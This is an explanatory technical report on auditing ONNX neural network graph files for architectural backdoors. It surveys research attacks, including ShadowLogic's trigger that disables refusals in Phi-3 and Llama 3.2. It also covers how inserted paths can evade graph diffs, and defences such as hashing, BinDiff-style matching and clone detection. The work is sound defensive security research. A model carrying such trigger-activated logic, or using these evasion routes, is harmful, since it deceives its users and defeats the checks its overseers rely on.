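# Auditing neural network graph files for inserted logic

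## What a model graph file contains and how logic can be added to it

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and performs a sequence of arithmetic operations on them to produce other numbers, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Training sets the constants used in these operations, called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Developers often ship a trained network as a model graph file, which contains the weights and a graph that lists the operations and the connections between them. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a widely used open format for such files, and much of the research on tampering with graphs uses it.

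Anyone with write access to the file can add operations to the graph without training data or retraining, and the altered file can still load and run. *Inserted logic* means operations in the graph that the model's stated architecture does not account for, whatever the intent behind them. An *architectural backdoor* is inserted logic that changes the model's output when a chosen input pattern, the trigger, is present. It is in the graph, not the learned weights. Without the trigger, the model behaves much as its users expect, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor and an auditor has to inspect the graph itself.

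### A five-node classifier

Take a small network that decides whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each kind of operation is an operator, each use of one is a node, and this graph has five nodes in a row:

1. Conv (convolution) slides sixteen small filters over the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each position.
2. Relu replaces every negative number with zero.
3. GlobalAveragePool averages each filter's responses over the whole picture, which leaves sixteen numbers.
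4. Flatten arranges the sixteen numbers in a single row.
5. Gemm, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, turns them into two scores, one for "cat" and one for "dog".

The photograph enters as a block of 1 × 3 × 224 × 224 numbers, representing one picture, three colour channels, 224 rows and 224 columns. Microsoft's *Graphs and IR*, a guide to the format, uses an input of the same shape as its example. If each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels, Conv has 16 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 weights and 16 added constants, and Gemm has 32 weights and two added constants, which makes 482 learned numbers in all. Relu, GlobalAveragePool and Flatten have none. Training can change the 482 numbers but not what the three weightless nodes do or how the five nodes connect, and architectural backdoors exploit this limit.

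### The parts of an ONNX file

In the ONNX specification, the outermost structure is the model, which contains one main graph and metadata such as the name and version of the tool that produced it. The main graph must declare the name, type and shape of its inputs and outputs. It also contains a list of nodes, each of which gives its operator, the names of the values it reads and the names of the values it produces. Nodes are connected only by these value names, so Relu follows Conv if Relu's input has the same name as Conv's output. Every node output in a graph must have a unique name, the nodes must be listed in an order in which they can run, and their connections must not form loops. An auditor can therefore trace any value back to its sources without running the model. A node can also have its own name, but this is optional and used only for diagnostics, so it is not evidence of what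 the node does.

The specification calls stored weights *initializers*, which are named arrays of numbers. An initializer is constant unless a graph input has the same name. In that case it is only a default, and a runtime (the program that executes the model) may let the caller override it. Large arrays may be stored in a separate file, which the main file must name. The main file can optionally include a SHA-1 digest, a short fingerprint of the separate file's contents. Checking only the main file's fingerprint may therefore leave the weights unchecked.

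Attributes are settings fixed when the graph is built, such as how far Conv moves its filters at each step. An attribute can also contain an array of numbers, so an inventory of constants that covers only the initializers is incomplete. Attributes can also contain entire graphs, and control-flow operators such as If and Loop use them to store their branches as nested subgraphs. According to ONNX's *Introduction to the IR*, a nested subgraph can capture values from the graph around it without declaring them as inputs. An If node may therefore list only the condition as an input while one of its branches reads the photograph. A tool that walks only the top-level list of nodes will miss both the operations in the branch and its use of the photograph.

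A model can also define local functions, which are operators whose bodies are made of other operators. The body is only a fallback, since a runtime may substitute its own implementation under the same name, so the auditor is not necessarily reading what runs. Custom operators are harder to audit because the file contains only their names, and the code that implements them is in other software. A runtime that lacks them must reject the model. An auditor can list them but needs that other software to learn what they do.

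Every model file lists the operator sets it uses and their versions. The version determines what each operator name means, and a newer version may add, remove or modify operators. ONNX's *API Reference* lists operator-set version 28 and version 14 of the file structure for release 1.23.0. Two exports of the same network can differ only because the exporting tools targeted different versions.

The ONNX specification defines a graph for inference (running a trained model) as free of side effects, so the same input gives the same output unless the graph contains random-number operators. Logic built from standard ONNX operators therefore cannot open a network connection or delete a file. It can only change what the model computes, but that can still cause serious harm. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes a design that leaks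 data between users whose requests the model processes together.

### Which files a graph audit covers

Pickle and safetensors files are also common on model hubs. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and many PyTorch checkpoints use it. Loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code that its author placed inside, before the model computes anything. This is a conventional malware problem. Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) write in *ShadowLogic*, a post for the security company HiddenLayer, that attackers have already used malicious code in model files to gain remote access to victims' machines. Safetensors is designed to avoid that danger. It stores named arrays of weights, with no executable code and no graph. The computation is defined in separate source code, so a clean safetensors file doesn't show whether that code is safe.

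A graph audit applies to ONNX and other formats that store the computation. Wickens and colleagues name TensorFlow, CoreML and OpenVINO as examples. TensorFlow requires extra caution because some of its standard operators read and write files. If a model is published as pickle or safetensors, the auditor first has to export a graph from the accompanying source code. For pickle, the auditor checks the file for malware before exporting the graph.

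### Training data, weights and graph

Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, distinguish between backdoors planted in the training data, the weights and the graph. BadNets, an attack that researchers at New York University published in 2017, uses the training data. The attacker adds a small pattern to some training pictures and gives them a wrong label, and the network learns to associate the pattern with that label. An attacker can also edit the weights directly after training.

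Poisoned data and edited weights both change a model's learned numbers, but the graph can be identical, node for node, to that of a clean model, so a graph audit will detect neither. There is also no general weight audit to fall back on. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that let a model's trainer keep a provable advantage over its users. An architectural backdoor, in turn, may leave all the original weights in place, and a check of the weights alone will miss it. A clean graph audit supports only the claim that the computation is the one the publisher describes, not that the model is safe.

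### From retraining experiments to exported files

Adding logic to a finished model is older than the term "architectural backdoor". In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) modified the compiled models inside mobile apps, adding a small detector for a physical object in front of the camera and logic that replaced the model's answer when the object appeared. The backdoor responded to its trigger 93.5% of the time, reduced accuracy by at most 1.4% and added less than two milliseconds of delay. They found that in 54 of 116 Android apps with such models, an attacker could easily swap the model for an altered one.

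What happens if the victim throws the weights away? Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, compared three backdoors: one from poisoned data (BadNets), one from hand-edited weights, and one of their own that added a weightless detector for a small checkerboard to the architecture. When the victim used the model as delivered, all three worked. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the trigger cut the accuracy of the model with the architectural backdoor from 80.2% to 10.0%, which is what guessing would achieve. The figures were 81.2% and 10.1% for poisoned data, and 77.0% and 19.6% for edited weights. (Each pair comes from the most effective of fifty trained models, on the reasoning that an attacker would also pick the best.)

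The backdoors behaved differently when the victim trained the model further. Bober-Irizar and colleagues took models for German traffic signs and continued training them on Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and the BadNets one faded slowly, while the architectural one stayed. They then reset all the weights and trained from scratch on photographs of twelve celebrities. Only the architectural backdoor still had an effect. With the checkerboard present, accuracy fell to chance, and in the published example the model labelled every face as Will Smith. The architectural backdoor survived because training changes weights and its detector, like the one in the five-node classifier, had none.

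The design could make the model fail, but the attacker could not choose which wrong answer it gave. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) adds that the backdoor fired only some of the time, that training could disable it, and that it relied on operations that ONNX did not support. The paper described a backdoor without these limits, which can respond to an arbitrary trigger, force a chosen answer and remain in the architecture whatever values the weights take. It also showed that an attacker can add such a backdoor after training.

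Langford and colleagues sorted the possibilities into twelve types and built one of each for a standard image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. All twelve worked on every triggered input, and none reduced accuracy on clean inputs. The median increase in running time was 5.4%, although one type made the model more than a hundred times slower, which any user would notice. The median change to the source code was nine lines. These results come from one small benchmark and mostly from one network.

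HiddenLayer then applied the idea to exported files. In an October 2024 post, Wickens and colleagues altered ONNX versions of three pretrained models without retraining them. An image classifier returned the name of a fish for each of eleven test photographs when a red square was present. An object detector stopped reporting a person when a cup was also in view. Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, produced a fixed sentence after a trigger word. The post demonstrates these changes on only a handful of inputs and gives no success rates.

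The follow-up paper, *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025), used the approach to switch off a language model's refusals. With the trigger present, Phi-3 complied with 62% of the harmful requests in a standard test set, and Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, complied with 70%. Neither unmodified model complied with any. Responses took about 1.2% longer. Schulz and colleagues reported the problem to the ONNX team. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) has since extended architectural backdoors to models that combine pictures and text, including image generators.

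It is not settled how well logic inserted into an exported file survives further training. The HiddenLayer post claims that it persists through fine-tuning but reports no experiment. Schulz and colleagues did not test this on language models either, but call it plausible based on earlier work with an image model. Childress and colleagues overstate the evidence. They write that ShadowLogic survived full retraining on ImageNet, a large image collection, and that Langford and colleagues had a 96.2% success rate after the same retraining, but neither result is in the original publications. Inserted logic does not carry over if a user rebuilds the network from clean source code, because it was added only to the exported file.

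### Detector, path and re-entry

Langford and colleagues observe that every successful architectural backdoor must detect the trigger, carry a signal away from the detector, and bring that signal back into the network at a later point, where it can affect the result. An auditor can look for each of these steps in a graph without knowing the trigger.

The detector works only on data in which the trigger is still recognisable. Langford and colleagues conclude that a defender can therefore concentrate on a few places: the raw input, the output, and any layers whose weights never change. In the five-node classifier only Conv reads the photograph, so a second node that reads it would call for an explanation. Their advice suits the case in which the victim trains the network and the attacker cannot predict what the inner layers will compute. In a finished model graph file, however, the weights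 are already fixed, so an attacker can study every layer and the auditor cannot rule out the middle of the network. An inventory of constants may expose detectors that compare the data with constants stored in the graph, but other detectors consist only of operators.

The taxonomy has three options for the path. A separate path runs beside the network's own computation and joins it only at the end. A shared path sends the signal through the network's own layers, so the graph shows no additional route. An interleaved path uses some of those layers, bypasses others, and contains several partial detectors. Langford and colleagues consider it potentially very difficult to find. The distinction matters when reading a scanner's output. *PAIT ONNX 200*, Palo Alto Networks' description of one commercial scanner's warning, defines an architectural backdoor as typically "a parallel path from model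 input to model output". This definition fits separate paths well, but fits shared and interleaved paths much less well.

At the point of re-entry, the signal either forces a particular answer or spoils the result. These two goals, combined with two ways of detecting and three paths, give the twelve types. Re-entry is a useful place to begin an audit because the file declares the model's few outputs, and anything that changes the answer must lie upstream of them.

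### How strong the evidence of a threat is

Researchers created every backdoor described so far, in models they had altered themselves. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, includes injecting a separate network into the computation graph in its entry *Modify AI Model Architecture*. A copy of the entry at PromptRiskDB gives its maturity as "demonstrated".

Childress and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write in their introduction that real-world evidence now exists. The incidents they list are a hijacked software dependency, models carrying ordinary malware, a benchmark that contains structural backdoors by design, and a commercial scanner's flagging of files on the model hub Hugging Face for backdoor-like subgraphs. Later in the survey, they concede that no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the flagged branches, and they class the branches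 as suspicious, not as confirmed exploits.

There seems to have been no publicly confirmed case since. Briglia and colleagues, writing in July 2026, argue that their attack is realistic by comparing it to the compromise of LiteLLM, a software package, but they name no model with a malicious graph. Security vendors illustrate their warnings with imagined cases. Palo Alto Networks uses a bank's cheque reader, and JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* uses a car that misreads street signs.

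The lack of reported attacks is hard to interpret, because a backdoor that stays dormant until its owner uses it would generate few complaints, and few organisations examine the graphs they download. Research has established that the attack works, and the 54 apps with replaceable models show that the opportunity exists. Nobody knows how often anyone has taken that opportunity, and counts of scanner warnings cannot settle the question until somebody demonstrates a working trigger in a flagged file.

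## Comparing a file with a trusted reference

An auditor who already trusts some copy of the model can compare the suspect file with it. Anything found only in the suspect file needs an explanation. The comparison begins with a check that takes seconds and may end with matching the two graphs node by node. Most of what researchers know about such matching comes from work on compiled programs.

### Hash checks

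A cryptographic hash function condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. When the suspect file and the reference have equal hashes, they are identical byte for byte and the auditor can skip the diff. The check has to include the separate weights file if there is one. ONNX's optional SHA-1 digest is not enough, because researchers have been able to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash since 2017. Computing a stronger hash, such as SHA-256, for every file is safer.

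Matching hashes don't show that the reference is clean. They also prove little if the expected hash came from the same server as the file, because an attacker who could replace one could probably replace the other. Digital signatures address this weakness.

Unequal hashes are weak evidence of tampering, because changing the version number in the metadata changes the hash just as adding a branch to the graph does. Schulz and colleagues, who built ShadowLogic, recommend hashing the full graph definition as well as the weights to detect any change in the nodes' connections or order. They also propose a public registry of hashes for verified releases from companies such as Meta and Microsoft.

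*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) proposed an exact-match rule for training. An expert builds and checks the graph that computes the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), then signs and publishes it with the model's code. Every later training step must reproduce that graph exactly. Counting the loss nodes would not be enough, because malicious code can compute a loss without calling the usual functions. Exact matching suits a graph that the same code rebuilds each time, but exported files pass through tools that rewrite them, so their auditors usually need a comparison that allows some differences.

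### Choosing the reference

The reference can be the publisher's own file or a fresh export from source code, and they catch different kinds of tampering.

The publisher's file is a useful reference for an auditor who got the model from somewhere else, such as a mirror or a colleague's disk. The same exporter probably produced both files, so there should be few harmless differences, and comparing hashes will often be enough. But this comparison can only expose changes made after publication, because any earlier change is in both files and won't appear in the diff.

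Comparing the file with a fresh export can expose logic added during or after the publisher's own export. Making the fresh export requires the model's source code and trained weights, and preferably the same versions of the export tools, because each difference in tooling changes the graph further. The comparison will not expose a backdoor already in the source code, like the one Bober-Irizar and colleagues wrote into the architecture.

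The exporter itself may also be compromised. Childress and colleagues warn that a compromised toolchain will insert the backdoor again each time the model is rebuilt from source. They suggest an old method from ordinary software, which is to build the same source with independently made tools and compare the results. For a model, this would mean exporting with two unrelated toolchains, which would produce many more harmless differences. They also advise developers to keep an accurate specification of the intended architecture while they build the model, since it can be hard to reconstruct later.

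### Normalising the two graphs

Two exports of the same network can differ in ways that do not affect what it computes. Normalisation removes these differences before matching starts. For ONNX files, most of the steps can be inferred from the format's features: converting both files to the same operator-set version, replacing calls to local functions with the functions' bodies, storing all constants in one form, including nested subgraphs, and ignoring node and value names while keeping the connections that the value names define.

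Comparing compiled programs raises the same problem, because compilers can make harmless changes between two builds. Dullien and Rolles, in *Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects* (2005), note that a compiler may use a different register for a value, reorder instructions, or invert a condition and swap the two branches that follow it. Many tools that compare programs also strip out constants. Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues, in *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem* (2022), explain that addresses and other fixed values produce a huge number of distinct instructions, and that normalising the code reduces these to a manageable vocabulary. An auditor of model files should keep the constants, because one of them may be the pattern that a trigger detector looks for.

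A normalisation rule can hide inserted logic from the comparison if it deletes nodes that were wrongly assumed to have no effect. The logic would still be in the file, so the auditor should keep the original graph and a record of what each rule removed.

### Matching by fixed points

Analysts use binary diffing to compare two compiled programs when they lack the source code, for instance to find out what a security patch repaired. Thomas Dullien described the basic idea in a 2003 talk at Black Hat, a security conference. A diffing tool computes a signature for every function in both programs and pairs the functions whose signature occurs exactly once in each. These pairs, called fixed points, help the tool match the remaining functions. Any function it cannot match may have changed.

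Dullien and Rolles developed this into the method behind BinDiff, which became a standard tool. They treat a program as a graph with a node for each function and a link for each call from one function to another. Each function has its own smaller graph of basic blocks, which are runs of instructions without a jump. A function's signature consists of the numbers of basic blocks, links between them, and calls to other functions.

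The tool pairs a function only if exactly one candidate in the other program is the closest match. If there is a tie, it leaves the function unpaired for now. It then looks at the functions that call, or are called by, each matched pair. A signature that forty functions share across the whole program may be unique among the three that a matched function calls, so this narrower search yields new pairs, whose neighbours the tool examines next. The search stops when a round produces no new pairs. The tool then repeats the procedure on the basic blocks inside each matched pair of functions, and on the instructions inside the blocks.

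For code in which only the order has changed, Dullien and Rolles used a trick with prime numbers. Each type of instruction gets its own prime, and the tool multiplies the primes of all the instructions in a block. With 3 for Conv, 5 for Relu and 7 for Gemm, any group with one of each comes to 105 in whatever order they appear, and no other combination gives 105. (To save time, the real tool keeps only the last 64 binary digits of the product, so long blocks can occasionally collide.)

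One test of the method compared two variants of the malicious program Bagle, one of which the analysts had already studied in detail. The method failed to pair only six functions, and only three of the paired ones had changed significantly. Of the 1,524 comments that the analysts had written on the matched functions of the known variant, all but ten transferred to the new one, and the run took less than 30 seconds. In a Microsoft security update, 8 of 1,655 functions had changed. The new version checked sizes that the old one had used without checking, which showed where the flaw had been. An auditor of a large model graph similarly wants to narrow thousands of nodes down to a handful that somebody can read.

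zynamics' *BinDiff Manual* describes the current form of the tool, which Google has since made open source. It tries a list of matching rules in order of quality, starting with a hash of the function's bytes. When several functions tie on one rule, BinDiff compares only those functions on the next rule. The result is a list of matched pairs and two lists of leftovers, one for each program. The leftovers in the suspect file are where a search for inserted logic begins.

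Leftovers can also be artefacts of the method. Bourquin, King and Robbins, in *BinSlayer* (2013), showed this with a simple test.

 

Bourquin and colleagues ran the basic algorithm on a small program and an identical copy, so every function had an exact match. The algorithm paired nine functions in its initial search and seven more through their neighbours, but it never paired the last three. Two of those had the same signature, so it could not distinguish them. The third was unique among the unpaired functions by the end, so repeating the initial search would have paired it, but not the other two.

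### Two altered copies of the classifier

The five-node classifier from the previous section (Conv, Relu, GlobalAveragePool, Flatten, Gemm) is small enough to diff by hand. We use the clean file as the reference and compare it with two altered copies.

In the merged copy, an optimiser has combined Conv and Relu into one operator, here called ConvRelu. The extended copy keeps all five original nodes and adds a block that takes the photograph and Gemm's two scores as input and produces the final scores. The block appears here as a single node called Block because what it computes doesn't affect the diff.

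Suppose the tool pairs two nodes only if they have the same operator, shapes and weights. Each operator occurs once in the reference, so every unchanged node in the file has only one possible match there, and the tool finishes matching in one pass.

| Copy | Matched | Left over in the reference | Left over in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | GlobalAveragePool, Flatten, Gemm | Conv, Relu | ConvRelu |
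| Extended | all five nodes | none | Block |

For the merged copy, the leftover nodes are in the same place in both files, between the photograph and GlobalAveragePool. The auditor only has to establish whether ConvRelu computes the same result as Conv followed by Relu, with the same 448 learned numbers. If the file defines ConvRelu as a local function, normalisation will already have expanded it into the two original nodes and the diff will be empty. If it is a custom operator, the auditor needs the software that implements it.

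A block with no counterpart in the reference is a much more serious finding if it reads the raw input and controls the answer. It could still be a legitimate but undocumented adjustment of the scores, and optimisers sometimes add nodes too. The diff therefore shows the auditor where to look but doesn't establish the block's purpose.

### Edit distance and why exact answers are costly

In real graphs, changes overlap and a node may have several plausible partners, so a tool needs a way to rank the possible matchings. Graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning one graph into the other by inserting, deleting or changing nodes and links. Mengin and Rossi (2021), in *Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem via Belief Propagation*, point out that a matching describes a list of these edits. A matched pair is a node that stayed the same or changed, an unmatched node in the reference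 is a deletion, and an unmatched node in the other file is an insertion.

In this example, every edit counts as 1, and the photograph and the final scores are fixed end points. Producing the merged copy takes at least five edits, which are changing Conv into ConvRelu, deleting Relu and its two links, and adding a link from ConvRelu to GlobalAveragePool. Changing Relu and deleting Conv instead also takes five, so the distance doesn't determine which of the two nodes became ConvRelu. Producing the extended copy also takes at least five edits, which are inserting Block, deleting the link from Gemm to the final scores, and adding Block's three links. An alarm based on the distance alone would treat a routine merge and an unexplained block the same way, so an auditor needs the list of edits.

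A related measure is the maximum common subgraph, the largest structure that the two graphs share. BinDiff approximates a version in which the best matching preserves the most links. The reference has six links, including those to the photograph and the final scores. The merged copy preserves four of them, and the extended copy preserves five.

Finding the best matching between two graphs exactly is slow because the number of possible pairings grows very quickly with their size. Two graphs of five nodes have 120 complete pairings, and two graphs of twenty nodes have more than two billion billion. Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method runs in manageable time on every large graph. Mengin and Rossi put the practical limit for exact edit distance at about a hundred nodes.

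Tools therefore approximate. Bourquin and colleagues first run BinDiff's matching and then apply the Hungarian algorithm to the leftovers. This is a classic method for assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Here the "cost" of pairing two functions is the difference between their three-number signatures. Mengin and Rossi's tool, QBinDiff, weighs the similarity of the nodes against the links that a matching preserves. It looks for the matching that maximises

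α × (total weight of the matched nodes) + (1 − α) × (total weight of the preserved links),

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the tool ignores the links, and at α = 0 it solves the maximum common subgraph problem. The default is 0.75. There is no correct value: Quarkslab, a security company that develops diffing tools, notes in its documentation that no single definition of a good mapping exists.

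The weights include a penalty *d* for inserting or deleting a node, and its value matters for audits. Pairing two nodes with similarity *s*, from 0 to 1, adds a penalty of 1 − *s*, while leaving both unmatched adds 2*d*, so pairing them lowers the total by *s* + 2*d* − 1. Mengin and Rossi set *d* to one half. The reduction is then *s*, which is never negative, so the tool pairs as many nodes as it can, even when they have little in common. This suits an analyst who wants a match for every function. In an audit, however, the tool could pair an inserted node with an unrelated node that an optimiser had removed, and list the insertion as a change. With *d* at one quarter, nodes with a similarity below one half would stay unpaired unless their links favoured the match.

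Mengin and Rossi tested QBinDiff on 817 pairs of program versions from three open-source projects, for which they had worked out the true matches largely by hand. On Zlib, a small compression library, QBinDiff found 99.5% of the true matches and BinDiff found 97.5%. On OpenSSL, a much larger encryption library, they found 78.3% and 68.1% respectively. *Improved Algorithm for the Network Alignment Problem with Application to Binary Diffing* (2021) compared QBinDiff with BinDiff and Diaphora, another common tool, and also found that tools that commit to locally good matches do well on similar programs and poorly on dissimilar ones. A model file and its reference should usually be similar, so most audits ought to be among the easier cases, unless an optimiser has heavily rewritten the graph.

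### Labels that summarise a neighbourhood

Weisfeiler-Lehman relabelling builds a node's surroundings into its label, whereas BinDiff's three-number signature describes a function without its surroundings. In a model graph, each node would start with its operator as its label. In every round, each node would get a new label that combines its current one with the labels of the nodes it reads from and the nodes that read from it. A hash keeps the labels short. After one round a label covers the immediate neighbours, and after three rounds everything within three links.

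Comparing two labels is much faster than comparing two graphs. Quarkslab's *weisfeiler lehman graph kernel for binary function analysis* applies the technique to compiled functions for this reason. Storing every function as a graph and comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, so the method condenses each function into a list of numbers that reflects both its code and its structure.

The number of rounds is a compromise. With too many, unchanged nodes no longer match the reference, as the extended copy of the classifier shows. Before the first round, all five original nodes have the same labels as in the reference. After one round, Gemm's label differs because its scores now go to Block. After two, Flatten's label also differs, as does Conv's, because a second node now reads the photograph that Conv reads. After three, the labels of Relu and GlobalAveragePool differ too, so none of the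 five labels matches the reference, although the nodes themselves have not changed. With too few rounds, different nodes can have the same label. In a stack of thirty identical layers, the middle ones have identical labels until the rounds reach an end of the stack.

### What carries over to model graphs

Model graphs are easier to compare than compiled programs. An analyst of a compiled program first has to reconstruct its functions and calls from machine code, which Mengin and Rossi note is sometimes impossible to do exactly. An ONNX file lists its nodes and connections. There are few operator types, and the standard ones have published definitions, so a comparison tool does not have to guess what a node does. The main graph has no loops, so the tool can work through it in order from input to output. The declared inputs and outputs give the comparison fixed points at both ends.

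Hashing the weights lets an auditor match many more nodes between the file and the reference. Two layers of a language model may have the same operators and shapes, but training will have given them different weights, so their hashes differ. BinDiff's byte hash serves the same purpose. The auditor has to compare the weights anyway, because *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a clean and an altered model whose graphs had the same nodes, shapes and file size.

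Repeated layers are hard to match to the reference when their weights have changed, for example because someone has fine-tuned the model or stored its weights at lower precision. The layers then look alike, as the two unmatched functions did in the *BinSlayer* test, and there may be dozens of them. If a file has 33 such layers and the reference has 32, a diff can show that one is extra but may pick the wrong one. Even in an unmodified file, a tool has to match nodes without weights, such as Relu, by their neighbours, and inserted logic often consists of such nodes.

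The manual for BinDiff, a tool that compares compiled programs, ranks matching by function name among its best rules and says false matches are highly unlikely. Bourquin and colleagues are more cautious, because very different functions can share a name such as "main". In a model file, an attacker would also have good reason to give an inserted node the name of a legitimate one. A tool can use names to suggest which nodes match, but it has to confirm each match by comparing their operators, weights and connections.

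### Learned similarity

From about 2017, researchers trained neural networks to judge whether two compiled functions came from the same source code. Most of these networks turn each function into a list of numbers, so that similar functions get similar lists. Graph matching networks, which a team from DeepMind and Google introduced in 2019, instead take two graphs at once. *ORCAS* (2025) describes them as using attention across the two graphs to compare the nodes of one with those of the other before giving a score. Their drawback is that they have to process every pair afresh.

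By 2022 there were more than a hundred papers on the problem, but few of their results were comparable. Marcelli and colleagues tested ten representative approaches on common data. Their main dataset came from seven open-source projects, which they compiled for three types of processor with different compilers and settings. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a true pair scores higher than a false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

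When only the compiler's version changed, a simple fuzzy hash (a fingerprint designed so that similar inputs get similar values) scored 0.99. When everything could change at once, it scored 0.55. Graph neural networks and graph matching networks scored about 0.87 on that harder task, the best result among the methods the team ran itself. That score overstates their usefulness to an analyst who needs the right answer, because the graph matching network ranked the true match first among 101 candidates only 45% of the time. A system from Tencent scored 0.98, but its developers ran that test themselves, on part of the data.

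Newer methods have overtaken these. HermesSim (2024) represents a function as a graph of what its instructions do and leaves out details that don't affect the meaning. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods, and HermesSim scored 0.99 on ordinary programs with all the compiler settings varying. It scored only 0.70 on programs that different people had written independently to solve the same task, where an older method, SAFE, scored 0.86. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that tools fail in different ways, and that combining them improved a search for known vulnerabilities by 13.4% over the best single tool. More recent work adds context from a program's call graph, as in *Pretraining on Call Graphs* (2026), or has a large language model check the candidate matches. *EXHIB* did not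 test methods based on language models, so it isn't clear which approach is now best.

An auditor of model files probably doesn't need learned similarity. It mainly helps to recover meaning from machine code, whereas a model graph names its operators. Learned similarity is also weak at handling inlining, the change that most resembles a merged layer, in which a compiler copies one function's body into another. Compilers do this often, and Shi and colleagues list it among the unsolved difficulties. Marcelli and colleagues had earlier switched it off when they built their data.

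Mengin and Rossi's results also count against using learned scores for diffing. They tested two learned measures in their own matcher, one of them a graph matching network, and trained both on functions from the programs under test. On OpenSSL, each found about 69% of the true pairs, while a simple count of features such as instructions, blocks and calls found 78%. The learned measures recognised near-duplicates very well but gave poor scores to functions that had changed more. Computing the scores took over ten hours with the graph matching network and about a minute and a half with the simple count. None of these studies used model graph files.

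### Who recommends graph diffs, and what anyone has measured

Childress and colleagues recommend tools that systematically compare an exported model with its intended architecture, and they describe such checks as a low-effort first line of defence. Schulz and colleagues recommend automated graph diffs for companies that redeploy models regularly. The company would store a baseline for each approved model, compare every deployed graph with it, and send any discrepancy to a person for review. Schulz and colleagues argue that this would catch ShadowLogic early because the attack adds constants and control-flow nodes. Their reasoning holds for added nodes, which have no match in a clean baseline, but they did not test it.

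Nobody seems to have tested how well graph diffs detect tampering in model files. A search found no measured detection rate or false-positive rate. The figures for BinDiff and QBinDiff show how well those tools match functions in compiled programs, so they can't substitute for a test on models.

Whether an auditor can detect logic inserted by a compromised compiler depends on which files they check. A diff between a clean reference and the final compiled model can expose the insertion, but a check of the source code, or of a graph saved before compilation, cannot. This difference could explain an apparent conflict in the survey, where one diagram shows a graph diff exposing such logic but the summary table lists compile-time insertions among the blind spots of static graph analysis.

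Childress and colleagues also write that graph diffs frequently fail against logic spread over many layers, but the work they cite for this is about activation clustering, a different defence that looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal values. With an exact reference, scattering the added nodes would not hide them, because each one would still have no match in the reference. Scattering helps the attacker when an optimiser has rewritten much of the graph and the auditor already has hundreds of harmless unmatched nodes to explain.

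## Searching for suspicious patterns without a reference

An auditor often has only the suspect file, because the publisher has released no source code and no trusted copy exists. Without a diff to narrow thousands of nodes down to a few, the auditor has to decide what suspicious logic would look like and search the whole graph for it. Software engineers and malware analysts have searched code for known patterns for decades. HiddenLayer, the company that demonstrated ShadowLogic, built a pattern scanner for model graphs, which is described in *ShadowGenes* (Schulz and Evans, 2025). The paper's test measured how well the scanner recognises families of models, not how well it detects tampering.

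### Four types of clone

Programmers often copy a piece of code and adapt it. Any bug in the original is then in the copies too, so researchers have built clone detectors to find the copies. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) distinguishes four types of clone. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in a model graph.

| Type | Difference between two pieces of source code | Equivalent in a model graph |
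|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only spacing, layout and comments | Only node names or the order of nodes in the file |
| 2 | Also names and fixed values | Also weights and other constants |
| 3 | Also some added, removed or changed statements | Also some added, removed or changed nodes |
| 4 | Different code with the same or similar behaviour | Different operators that compute the same function |

An operator that takes the larger of each number and zero could replace Relu in the five-node classifier. The result would be a Type 4 clone, because the two operators produce the same output.

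Token-based detectors split the code into its smallest meaningful units, drop spacing and comments, and look for repeated sequences. Those that also replace every name and fixed value with a placeholder find Type 2 clones. Tree-based detectors parse the code into a tree that reflects its grammar, condense each branch into a hash or a list of numbers, and compare those. They can miss a clone that begins in one branch and ends in another. Graph-based detectors link each statement to the statements whose data or decisions it depends on, then search for similar subgraphs. They come closest to what a model auditor needs, because a model file already stores such a graph.

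To detect Type 3 clones, a tool needs a threshold for how much two pieces of code may differ, and researchers disagree on where to set it. Type 4 clones are even harder to detect. The survey, which covers work up to 2017, found very few tools that tried to detect them, and those performed poorly. Researchers have since turned to large language models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) argues that these models can recognise related code even when its syntax differs, but adds that a usable detector must give the same verdict each time. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (2025) addresses code that does something not represented in the detector's training data. An auditor would often face this problem, since inserted logic may do something no earlier example did.

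### Clones in Simulink diagrams

The published work most similar to searching model graphs is on clone detection in Simulink, a program that engineers use to design control software for vehicles. They draw blocks, such as adders, delays and switches, and connect them with lines that carry signals. The resulting diagram is a dataflow graph, like an ONNX graph.

Deissenboeck, Hummel and colleagues (2008), in *Clone Detection in Automotive Model-Based Development*, added a clone search for these diagrams to ConQAT, an open-source tool for checking software quality. ConQAT flattens the diagram by replacing each subsystem with the blocks inside it. It then labels each block with its type and, where one type covers several functions, the setting that distinguishes them, such as sine or cosine. The labels omit names, colours and positions. They also omit numerical constants, because the team wanted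 to find parts that could become a single reusable component with adjustable numbers.

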